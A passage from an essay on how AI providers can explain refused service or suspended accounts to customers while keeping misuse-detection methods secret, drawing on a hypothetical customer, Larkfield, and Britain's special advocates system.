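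The need for secrecy limits how much a provider can explain. If it told a misuser that a filter had noticed 40 similar requests sent from three accounts, the misuser would spread the next attempt across more accounts. A notice could also expose the victim who reported an attack, or warn a suspect during a police investigation. But many refusals can be explained without revealing detection methods, such as those made because a customer's ownership has changed or a contract is missing. OpenAI already names the requirement when a user's security settings lapse.

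Even when the method is secret, the provider can often disclose the conduct. Larkfield needs to know which network it is accused of attacking, but not how the software flagged its requests. But sometimes disclosing the conduct would reveal the method or the informant. In some national security cases like this, Britain uses *special advocates*, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. A provider could let an independent assessor read the whole file and challenge it on the customer's behalf. Larkfield still couldn't answer an accusation it hadn't heard, and the assessor might not know that the clinic had recently changed its name.
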